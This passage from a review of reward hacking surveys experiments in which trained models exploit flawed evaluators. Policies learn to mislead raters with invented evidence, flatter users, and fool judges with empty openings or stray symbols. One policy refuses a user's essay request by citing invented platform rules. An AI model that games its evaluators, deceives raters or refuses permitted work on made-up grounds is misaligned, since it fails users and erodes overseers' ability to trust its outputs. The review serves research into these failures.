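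*Kevin* (2025) describes a similar but accidental case from training models to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. A seven-billion-parameter model often failed to write a working kernel and instead copied the reference program it was supposed to replace. The developers think these copies were probably the only responses that earned reward on the harder tasks. They switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, which found a subtler exploit. When asked to combine several operations into one efficient kernel, it combined only the simple ones and left the computationally demanding ones unchanged.

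Easy tasks are not always safe, though. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect trained a one-billion-parameter model to write short passages under rules such as using no commas. The reward combined a score for following the rules with a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". The company varied the difficulty by changing how many rules counted and how it combined them.

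| Score for following the rules | How the score behaved | Steps until half the responses used "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Must satisfy every rule | Stayed near zero | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | Perfect from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | Perfect from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

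The exploit spread fastest when the task was impossible for the model, quickly when the task was trivial, and slowest when the model could still improve at the task. Adding a rule against the letter "v" made the model use "silver" more, even though the word contains a "v", because the rule made the intended score harder to raise.

The two experiments differ on easy tasks because the judges in Lyu and colleagues' runs only accept or reject, while the hidden bonus raises even a perfect passage's score. If every passage follows the rules, only "silver" makes their scores differ, so the advantage depends entirely on it.

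### Frequency and association with good work

Egashira and colleagues found that a flaw's association with good work affects what training does with it, as did Wang, Hao and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues could predict the first exploit without measuring this association, probably because of the exploits they studied. They counted a response as an exploit only if it contained no real attempt at the problem, such as a lone brace in place of an answer. None of their 14 patterns could accompany a correct solution, so they could rank the patterns using only how often the policy wrote each one and how often the judge accepted it.

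A word, tone or format can appear in both good and bad answers, so training on the judge's correct verdicts can make it more or less common before the flaw has much effect. Measuring exposure only at the start would therefore underestimate it for a feature like "add the first", which became more common along with correct arithmetic, and overestimate it for one like "let me verify", which became less common.

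Frequency is also a weaker guide when the rest of the training set-up changes, as programming runs by Deng and colleagues showed, so their simulator accounts for the whole set-up. They fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict runs of a model with 4 billion. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates based on five real runs of the larger model. Prompt orders they chose with the simulator's help delayed exploitation by an average of 96.6% compared with four orders that were more standard. Exposure works best for comparing exploits within one run, where they share a policy, judge and prompts.

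The starting model also matters. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models from different families varied widely in how much they exploited tests after identical training. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model specialised for programming, exploited them most. On a separate set of programming problems, its rate of exploit-like solutions rose from 4% to 41%. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which Llama-3.1-8B, unlike Qwen models of similar size, resisted exploiting flaws even after researchers had primed it with examples.

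All three controlled studies used small models for their main experiments, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Size may matter less for the arithmetic results, since Egashira and colleagues saw the same delays, plateaus and collapses in a 32-billion-parameter model. The narrow tasks and artificial conditions are harder to dismiss as limitations. Wang, Hao and colleagues added one bias at a time, and Lyu and colleagues had to teach their policy the exploits.

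Real evaluators have several flaws at once, and these can interact. When Egashira and colleagues combined the rule against English with the false reward for "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it from writing "Certainly", and the combination only delayed its training. OLMo collapsed completely under the same combination, although neither flaw had caused a collapse by itself.

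## What happened when models were trained on the verdicts of real people and real judges?

Researchers who plant a flaw in an evaluator know what to look for, but developers who use ordinary evaluators usually learn about a flaw only after a policy has exploited it, and only if they have another way to measure quality. Cases involving ordinary evaluators are messier than controlled experiments, but they show whether training finds flaws that nobody planted.

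### A robot hand that seemed to hold a ball

One of the first examples came from RLHF research in 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on people's choices between short video clips. One robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding it.

The raters erred systematically because a flat video shows any viewer little depth. The exploit was also easy, since blocking the camera's view of the ball takes less control than grasping it. OpenAI responded by adding lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. The case is an anecdote, with no error rates or record of how fast the behaviour spread, but a view from another angle would have shown that the hand was empty.

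### Raters who approved more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured a similar effect in language models. They trained models with ordinary RLHF methods, then paid people to judge responses from before and after training. Both tasks had known correct answers, so they could check whether the responses raters approved were correct.

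In the first task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the second task, the policy wrote a program. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers based the true reward on untimed readers' answers in the first task and on an average of 34 tests per problem in the second.

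The raters judged responses to 250 questions in each task without knowing which policy had written them. They earned more for correct judgements.

Wen and colleagues used automated substitutes for these raters during training. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on human judgements of similar answers and arguments, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple.

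| Reward used in training | Change in raters' approval | Raters' error rate | Raters' false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: model of similar judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: model of Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rates only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions does not explain why these rates rose. In the first row, raters were wrong more than half the time after training.

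Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the reward, so a few gullible raters did not cause the result. Raters also put in no less effort, spending slightly longer on programs from the trained policy and writing slightly more tests.

The raters' comments help explain what had changed. On the reading task, the policy invented evidence both before and after training, but after training the inventions were more believable and the arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The trained policy's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them hard to check by reading. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Raters therefore relied on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full test suite, while the starting policy's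 program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but the starting policy's error was easy to find because its program had a clearer structure.

This fits the premises about systematic errors and features that are easy to produce. Raters tended to check programs in the same way, with a few simple tests. A program that handles simple cases is also easier to write than one that handles every case.

To check that the flawed rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness and had raters judge the results on 160 of the questions. This time correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate increased much less. On the reading task, this training did not improve the arguments, and many raters said they were unsure. On the programming task, raters became more confident and their confidence matched the truth better. The imperfect rewards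 made the difference, so reinforcement learning does not inevitably make errors harder to catch.

The experiment shows that a policy trained to satisfy an imitation of human judgement can also mislead real people. It doesn't show how quickly training on people's own verdicts would find their weaknesses. It also doesn't show when the policy began to mislead people, because raters saw only the starting and final policies.

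The programming reward was also closer to a planted flaw than the other two, because the researchers built it to copy a weakness they had observed. Its correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another and above the 0.49 between raters' verdicts and true correctness. A policy rewarded for passing two easy tests will tend to write programs that fail harder ones, so the more informative result is that its programs also passed tests that raters had made up themselves.

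Two features of the reading task made deception easier. Evaluators had only three minutes with a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. The policy may also have had little chance of working out the right answer, since Wen and colleagues list only the question and the two options among its training inputs. If it never saw the passage, it could do little to raise its score except argue more persuasively. But they also describe arguments that quote real fragments of the passage, so the list may be incomplete.

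Developers could easily miss this kind of failure, because they often judge progress by asking people which responses are better. Wen and colleagues also tried an automated detector that uses a model's internal state. An earlier version had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but the detector did little better than chance on the models trained with RLHF.

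### A flattering update to ChatGPT

Users' own ratings played a part in the failure of an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it within days, after users complained that the model praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything.

On 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, a bias that studies of raters had found.

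OpenAI's usual evaluations had not revealed the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Because that trial measured what users liked, it could not show whether their preferences were mistaken. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release.

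The episode is weaker evidence about cause than the experiment by Wen and colleagues. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the user ratings. It also did not say in its account how early in training the sycophancy appeared.

### A judge that accepted "Thought process:"

Policies trained against model evaluators have found much cruder exploits. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received each question with its reference answer and checked whether the policy's response matched that answer.

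During a single pass through 30,000 questions, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions, its entire response was "Thought Process:" in 94.26% of cases. Nearly all the other responses were similar openings, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct. The responses contained no answers, so the researchers could see that quality had collapsed without using a second evaluator.

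Zhao and colleagues then tested how far the weakness extended by giving judges ten worthless responses to the questions in five datasets. The judge from the failed run accepted "Thought process:" on 67% to 91% of questions, depending on the dataset, and accepted a lone colon on 91% of grade-school mathematics questions. This weakness was not apparent from its grading of ordinary responses. On Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.88 against human graders, compared with 0.90 for GPT-4o.

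Many worked solutions in a model's pretraining text begin with phrases like this, so to learn the exploit, the policy probably had to learn little more than to stop after the opening.

A larger judge could be easier to fool. The 72-billion-parameter judge accepted the ten worthless responses 66.8% of the time on average, while the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family accepted them 12.6% of the time. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and compare their own answer with the reference, ignoring the response. Such a judge could accept an opening phrase because it contains no answer that could contradict the reference.

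They tested this explanation by removing the question from the judge's prompt. On grade-school mathematics, the large judge's average acceptance rate for the worthless responses fell from 87.6% to zero. On a dataset of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

Chance also affects whether training finds such a flaw. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers repeated training on mathematics problems with ten random seeds and a judge that answered only yes or no. Five of the ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses, and the behaviour became fixed within about 170 steps. The judge had the flaw in every run, but the runs differed in which responses the policy happened to sample and how training then reinforced them.

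Developers can remove such weaknesses once they are known. Zhao and colleagues labelled the first sentences of 20,000 solutions as wrong answers and added them to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter judge. The judge then accepted their worthless responses only 0.1% of the time, though they did not train a policy against it. In the experiment with ten seeds, training the judge further on strings known to fool it cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses. A new search still found strings that the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

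### A more accurate verifier that training exploited

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that a more accurate verifier is not always harder to exploit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with a two-stage verifier. A program first compared the final answer with the reference, and a language model then checked any answer the program rejected.

For the second stage, they first used a general model with 1.5 billion parameters, then fine-tuned it on examples of correct grading, which improved its accuracy. In a separate run, they used xVerify-3B-Ia, a larger verifier that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. The table's precision and recall figures cover only answers that the program had not already accepted. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts.

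| Second-stage model | Precision | Recall | Accepts empty symbols | Accepts gibberish | Exploited in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 23.6% | 20.8% | No |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 29.5% | 10.6% | Yes |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.0% | No |

The researchers also had GPT-4o grade the policy's responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. For about the first 450 steps, its grades stayed close to the fine-tuned verifier's. The training reward then surged, while GPT-4o's grades eventually fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of meaningless text.

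GPT-4o was a reasonable but imperfect check. Its kappa with human graders was 0.93 on ordinary responses, but Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a lone colon as an answer on 24% of grade-school mathematics problems. Such errors would make the gap between proxy and true reward look smaller than it was, so they cannot explain the divergence. Results on separate mathematics tests, which did not depend on the verifier, were consistent with the divergence. Even at its best checkpoint, the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier averaged 55.6%, compared with 57.3% for the policy trained with the general model and 55.0% for one trained with the program alone.

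It is less clear why the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier and not the original. Fine-tuning made the verifier slightly more likely to accept empty symbols but less likely to accept gibberish. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was not strong enough to exploit the original. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the exploits, because writing a single brace takes no more skill for one verifier than for the other.

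More likely, both verifiers were near the point where the exploit starts to earn more than the policy's other responses. A small rise in the acceptance rate could then decide the outcome, and so could luck, as it did in the experiment with ten seeds.

The exploit was crude but took hundreds of steps to appear, perhaps because the policy, like the one Lyu and colleagues studied, hardly ever wrote such responses at first.

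Huang and colleagues recommend verifiers like xVerify-3B-Ia because such verifiers write no chain of reasoning that a policy's response could steer. The training reward from this verifier stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout the run. But xVerify-3B-Ia had twice as many parameters as the other two verifiers and was trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. It was also the most accurate of the three, so high accuracy did not itself make a verifier vulnerable.

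Evaluators that score each step of a solution have failed in related ways. Gupta and Joshi report that 43% of the reward gained in training against one such evaluator disappeared when researchers reworded the policy's responses, so that part of the gain had come from phrasing rather than better reasoning. In another case, a small model's accuracy on grade-school math fell from 71% to 31%.

### Longer answers that satisfied more criteria

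When a judge scores open-ended answers against a rubric, the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. If the judge marks criteria worth 6 points out of 10 as met, the response earns 0.6. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports training runs on medical and science questions with two judges. GPT-4o-mini was cheap but made many mistakes, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of criteria with the panel of three frontier models that the researchers used to check the results.

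With the weaker judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the judge had newly credited, and counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. The share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

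A rise in the share of credits that are wrong doesn't prove on its own that the policy was exploiting the judge more. Suppose the judge wrongly credits 100 new criteria in every period. If it correctly credits 156 at first but only 54 later, because the policy has stopped improving, the wrong share rises from 39% to 65% even though the judge makes the same number of mistakes.

Results on HealthBench, whose medical criteria come from physicians, are more informative. The policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended. Each configuration was trained only once, but larger policies (14 and 32 billion parameters) showed the same rise in wrong credits.

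The weaker judge's mistakes were systematic. In about a third of the cases where it wrongly gave credit, the criterion required two things and the response contained only one. In about a fifth, the response addressed the right topic without making the specific point. These errors favour responses that are easier to write, since mentioning a drug is easier than explaining correctly when a patient should avoid it. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training, and the stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often.

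The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, collected its responses, and measured how likely the policy was to write the same responses without seeing the rubric. This likelihood should rise as the policy learns to follow the rubric. With the weaker judge, it stopped rising partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training reward kept rising.

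The rubrics themselves were a second problem, which a better judge did not solve. The panel compared the medical policy's responses from before and after training with the stronger judge. Its members preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

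About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a type of formatting. Less than 9% depended on whether claims were true or on what the response left out. A policy could therefore raise its score on almost any prompt by adding material, and its responses became longer, with more claims and more false ones. The evidence that this weighting caused the change is correlational, because the researchers did not retrain with different rubric weights.

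*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides a more direct test. The researchers also trained a model on medical rubrics, and it learned to meet more of the criteria. But its responses became less appropriate than the untrained model's, according to physicians' criteria held out of training. In one response to an emergency, the advice to call 911 came only after 2,165 characters. This can happen when the score is a simple weighted sum of the criteria, because meeting several easy ones can make up for missing one that matters.

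The researchers then kept the wording of the criteria but grouped them, giving credit only when a response met every criterion in a group. This recovered a third of the lost quality, whereas making answers shorter recovered almost none. Part of the flaw was therefore in how the scores were added up, and length was mostly a symptom.

### An exploit that fooled the reference judge too

In most of these cases, a stronger evaluator revealed the problem. That method fails if the policy learns something that also fools the stronger evaluator. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports this with GPT-OSS-120B, which had performed well as the stronger judge of rubrics.

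The researchers treated GPT-OSS-120B's scores, from 0 to 9, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate them. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do from examples of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. The researchers then trained policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against each judge for up to 1,200 steps.

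Policies trained against judges that scored immediately approached the maximum training score, but their scores from GPT-OSS-120B eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

With the reasoning judges, GPT-OSS-120B's scores also kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. From the measurements alone, the researchers would have concluded that the reasoning judges had solved the problem.

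The researchers discovered otherwise when they read the responses. Asked for a 350-word essay about personal habits, a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B refused, claiming that the platform's rules did not allow it to write essays. It then added a line announcing the end of the response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented rule that prohibited exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers examined more than 100 of the policy's responses and found the same strategy throughout.

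The strategy also worked on a different judge and test. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of responses, this policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. A second policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, about level with OpenAI's o3. It had learned to add invented requirements to the user's request and meet them. GPT-4.1 often treated these requirements as the user's own and marked down the other response for missing them.

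This exploit was more elaborate than a single brace, which may be why it took so long to emerge. Once the policy had learned it, it could apply the same template to every prompt, changing only the invented rule to fit the request. The exploit was hard to block. The judge's instructions already warned against this kind of manipulation, and the exploit still worked on GPT-OSS-120B after the researchers rewrote the instructions to describe it.

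A judge's agreement with the reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did not predict these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the largest judge that scored without reasoning first reached 88 after it was trained, and the smaller of the two reasoning judges reached 86. GPT-OSS-120B's scores fell for policies trained against the first judge, while policies trained against the second raised their scores by deceiving it.

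The reasoning examples seem to be why the policies could fool judges they had not trained against. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without showing them GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, the policies fooled only the judge they had trained against. A judge that learns to reason like GPT-OSS-120B may also acquire its blind spots, so that a policy trained against that judge learns to exploit flaws in GPT-OSS-120B too. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, but it comes from the same developer as GPT-OSS-120B, and even judges from different developers make many of the same mistakes. An independent check therefore has to make different errors from the training judge, and greater accuracy does not guarantee that.

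## Do noisy ratings protect against this?

Human raters are inconsistent, both with one another and from day to day. If this randomness is large and a bias is small, training might never find the bias. Zack Davis supports this objection with an experiment by David Rolnick and colleagues (2017), who trained networks to recognise handwritten digits using twenty random labels for every correct one. The networks still learned to recognise digits well. Davis asks why biased human ratings would cause more than a small loss of performance.

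The networks succeeded because the correct label was still the most common one for each kind of image. If random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, an image of a 7 is labeled "7" about 14% of the time and each other digit less than 10% of the time. A network that learns the most common label will therefore be right. As Davis notes, this requires the correct label to be more common than any single wrong one. Systematic errors can violate that condition. For example, if most raters approve answers with invented citations, the most common label for those answers is "good".

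Policy training also responds to biases that would not affect a classifier's accuracy. Suppose raters approve 30% of hesitant wrong answers and 40% of confident ones. Most raters reject both kinds, so a classifier that predicts the majority verdict makes no mistakes. But a policy learns from average scores, so on a problem it cannot solve, a confident wrong answer earns more reward (0.4) than a hesitant one (0.3).

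### What random errors do to the gradient

Suppose an evaluator accepts wrong responses with probability a and rejects right ones with probability b, whatever else is true of the response. If the true reward R\* is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, the expected score is

E[R | R\*] = (1 − b)R\* + a(1 − R\*) = a + (1 − a − b)R\*.

If a grader marks wrong answers right with probability a and right answers wrong with probability b, an answer's expected score is a plus its true reward (0 or 1) multiplied by D = 1 − a − b, known as Youden's index. The constant a raises every expected score equally, so subtracting the mean score removes it. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the average policy gradient has the same direction as under perfect grading and 70% of the length. When D is 0, the average gradient is zero. When D is negative, wrong answers score higher on average than right ones, and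 training makes the policy worse.

Random rating errors still reward individual wrong answers. But every kind of wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted, so none has a lasting advantage over the others.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which makes noise more costly on hard prompts. Rad and colleagues show that the share p of bad responses then falls at the rate

η (D/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

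where σ is the standard deviation and η sets the step size. Take an evaluator that flips 20% of its verdicts, so D = 0.6. On a prompt that the policy gets right half the time, σ is 0.5 with or without the flips, and learning is 60% as fast as under perfect grading. On a prompt that it gets right 5% of the time, false positives raise σ from 0.22 to 0.42, and learning is only 31% as fast.

As long as D is positive, the formula predicts that the policy will eventually stop making mistakes. False negatives affect how quickly this happens. After t steps, the error rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² if the evaluator never rejects a right answer, and in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. Cutting the remaining errors tenfold takes about three times as many steps in the first case and ten times as many in the second.

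### How much random error training tolerates

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 programming problems and randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems. The table gives its accuracy after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs.

| False-positive rate a | False-negative rate b | D | Accuracy after training |
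|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The sign of D predicted whether the model improved. The two runs with D = 0.3 differ because false positives did more harm than false negatives. The 1/t² result doesn't contradict this, because it applies to the end of training. On a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the same formula gives learning that is 2.3 times faster with the false negatives than with the false positives, because σ is 0.19 instead of 0.44.

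The runs were too short to show whether noisy training would eventually catch up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes a test with two smaller Qwen models on grade-school mathematics that sampled more responses per problem to compensate for noise. The accuracy gap persisted even with much more computation. "Rate, not fate" may hold for unlimited training but not for the training that developers can afford.

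Larger amounts of noise can also do surprisingly little damage. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the verdict on every answer to a randomly chosen 40% of questions. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. Training collapsed when the verdicts were reversed on 50% of questions.

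Lv and colleagues suggest that wrong answers contain reasoning worth rewarding. A simpler explanation is that opposing updates partly cancel. Of every 100 questions, 60 push the policy the right way and 40 push it back, leaving a net push from 20. But Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of questions had reversed verdicts, which cancellation does not explain. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning.

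Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) report similar tolerance for noise on short Python problems in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They scored each program by the share of three tests it passed and sometimes reversed all the results for a group of responses. With up to 20% of groups reversed, Qwen3-8B's scores late in training were within one percentage point of those from clean training, and at 30% they were about two points lower. Performance fell substantially at 40%. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the confidence interval at 20% ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

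How the errors are grouped matters too. Reversing every accept-or-reject verdict in a group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p)A, and each group's advantages are either correct or exactly reversed. Flipping verdicts independently can reverse some and not others, which can change how the responses in a group rank against each other. In a group of eight, independent flips at a 10% rate leave every verdict correct only 43% of the time, compared with 90% for whole-group reversals at the same rate.

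Plesner and colleagues found that reversing individual programs' results did more harm than reversing all the results for a question, the opposite of what Lv and colleagues expected. At a 10% rate, reversing individual results lowered Qwen3-8B's best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing all the results for a question lowered it to 0.891. Most of these comparisons used only one or two runs per setting.

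Training settings can make noise much more harmful. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in the experiments of *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data. The researchers had also turned off clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Turning it back on in a short test recovered about six points.

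### Wrong labels that stay wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reach a much less reassuring conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems whose reference answers were all wrong. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower than after training on correct answers, and no better than that of a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Even when only 10% of the reference answers were wrong, accuracy fell by about 1.5 points.

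The wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes rather than random flips, and each stayed attached to its problem throughout training. A policy that repeated its usual mistake got full reward every time it saw that problem. Its average training reward was 149% higher than with correct labels, because its old mistakes were easier to reproduce than right answers.

If every reference is wrong, right answers always fail and D cannot be positive. A theory of random errors therefore predicts that the policy will get steadily worse, but Zhu and Kang's model did not. One likely reason is that each wrong label rewarded a different mistake, so the updates had little in common beyond the answer format.

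*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that a wrong label affects training only if the policy can write a response that matches it. Using random integers as reference answers should therefore have little effect, because most groups of responses contain no match and produce no gradient. Yet Zhu and Kang found that training on random labels left accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. The rare matches may be responsible, because a single match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of nearly four, and the update reinforces whatever produced it.

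Wrong labels in real datasets can also hurt training. Zhu and Kang had to correct most of a sample of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original labels than on the corrected ones.

Whether an error recurs accounts for much of the disagreement between these studies:

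| Study | Error | Can the policy benefit from it repeatedly? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | 20% of groups reversed, redrawn at each visit | No | Within 1 point of clean training |
| Lv and colleagues | 40% of questions reversed | Hardly | 4 points lower on MATH-500 |
| Zhu and Kang | The model's own mistakes as labels | Yes, on the same problem | 9 points lower on MATH-500 |
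| Plesner and colleagues | A small language model as judge | Probably, on many problems | Best score 0.704 instead of 0.900 |

In the 150 steps that Lv and colleagues plot, the policy trained on at most about 19,000 of its 57,000 problems, so it was unlikely to encounter the same reversed question twice.

The judge in the last row was a four-billion-parameter model that predicted whether programs would pass their tests. Its scores kept rising while the policy's real performance peaked early and then fell. A 30-billion-parameter judge did much better, with a best score of 0.871. Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once, and the judges had different error rates, so the comparison does not prove that systematic errors caused the damage. But it is consistent with the finding in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that random errors mostly slow training, while systematic false positives can ruin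 it.

Researchers can partly correct for random errors if they know the error rates. Because the expected score is a + DR\*, the adjusted score (R − a)/D averages to the true reward. *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and Liu, 2025) develops this correction and a second one that adjusts the gradient. Both improved on uncorrected training, which could severely reduce performance. Gupta and Joshi report that one Llama model's score on science questions fell from 73.9 to 43.9 in these experiments.

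The correction treats all wrong responses alike, so it can't remove an error that favours some of them. Zhu and Kang tested the gradient version with half the labels wrong. Even with the true error rates, it did not consistently help. Four other modified algorithms also failed to recover the lost performance.

### Can a model learn from random rewards?

Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) reported that some Qwen models got better at mathematics even when trained with random rewards or with reference answers intended to be wrong. If that were generally true, the quality of an evaluator would hardly matter.

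The wrong-answer result now looks weaker. Zhu and Kang rechecked the labels and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had marked an equivalent form of the answer as wrong. Shao and colleagues' model had come within 5 points of one trained on correct labels. After Zhu and Kang removed the right answers, the gap was 9 points.

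*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a similar experiment that used each model's most common answer rejected by a verifier as the label. Qwen models still generalised to new problems when almost all the labels were corrupted, while Llama models earned high training rewards but did worse on new problems. The labels may have included right answers in forms that the verifier did not recognise.

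When rewards ignore the answer altogether, D = 0 and the scores provide no direction, so mislabelled answers cannot explain a consistent gain. The gain must come from another part of training. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already tends to write, even if the rewards are random.

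Training on random rewards helps only if the model's existing habits are good. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that random rewards could help on tasks a model was already good at, but that Llama-3.1-8B made no meaningful gains in mathematics and neither of the models tested improved on hard logic problems. In other experiments with uninformative rewards, Rad and colleagues found a gain of 0.6 points, while Lv and colleagues found a collapse. Results from random rewards are therefore poor evidence that training ignores an evaluator's flaws, though they do show that training can amplify a habit even when no score favours it.

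### Adding noise to a biased judge

Real ratings contain both noise and bias, and random flips do not remove the bias. Take the imagined judge that favours confident answers, and flip 20% of its verdicts at random. An average score of r becomes 0.2 + 0.6r. With the same starting policy as before, the mean score rises from 0.23 to 0.338, and the pushes on the logits are:

| Behaviour | Share | Score without flips | Score with flips | Push without flips | Push with flips |
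|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.80 | +0.039 | +0.023 |
| Wrong, confident | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.56 | +0.111 | +0.067 |
| Wrong, hesitant | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.150 | −0.090 |

Noise in the ratings shrinks every push to 60% of its former size, so it slows the exploit and honest learning equally. Confident errors still get almost three times the push that right answers get.

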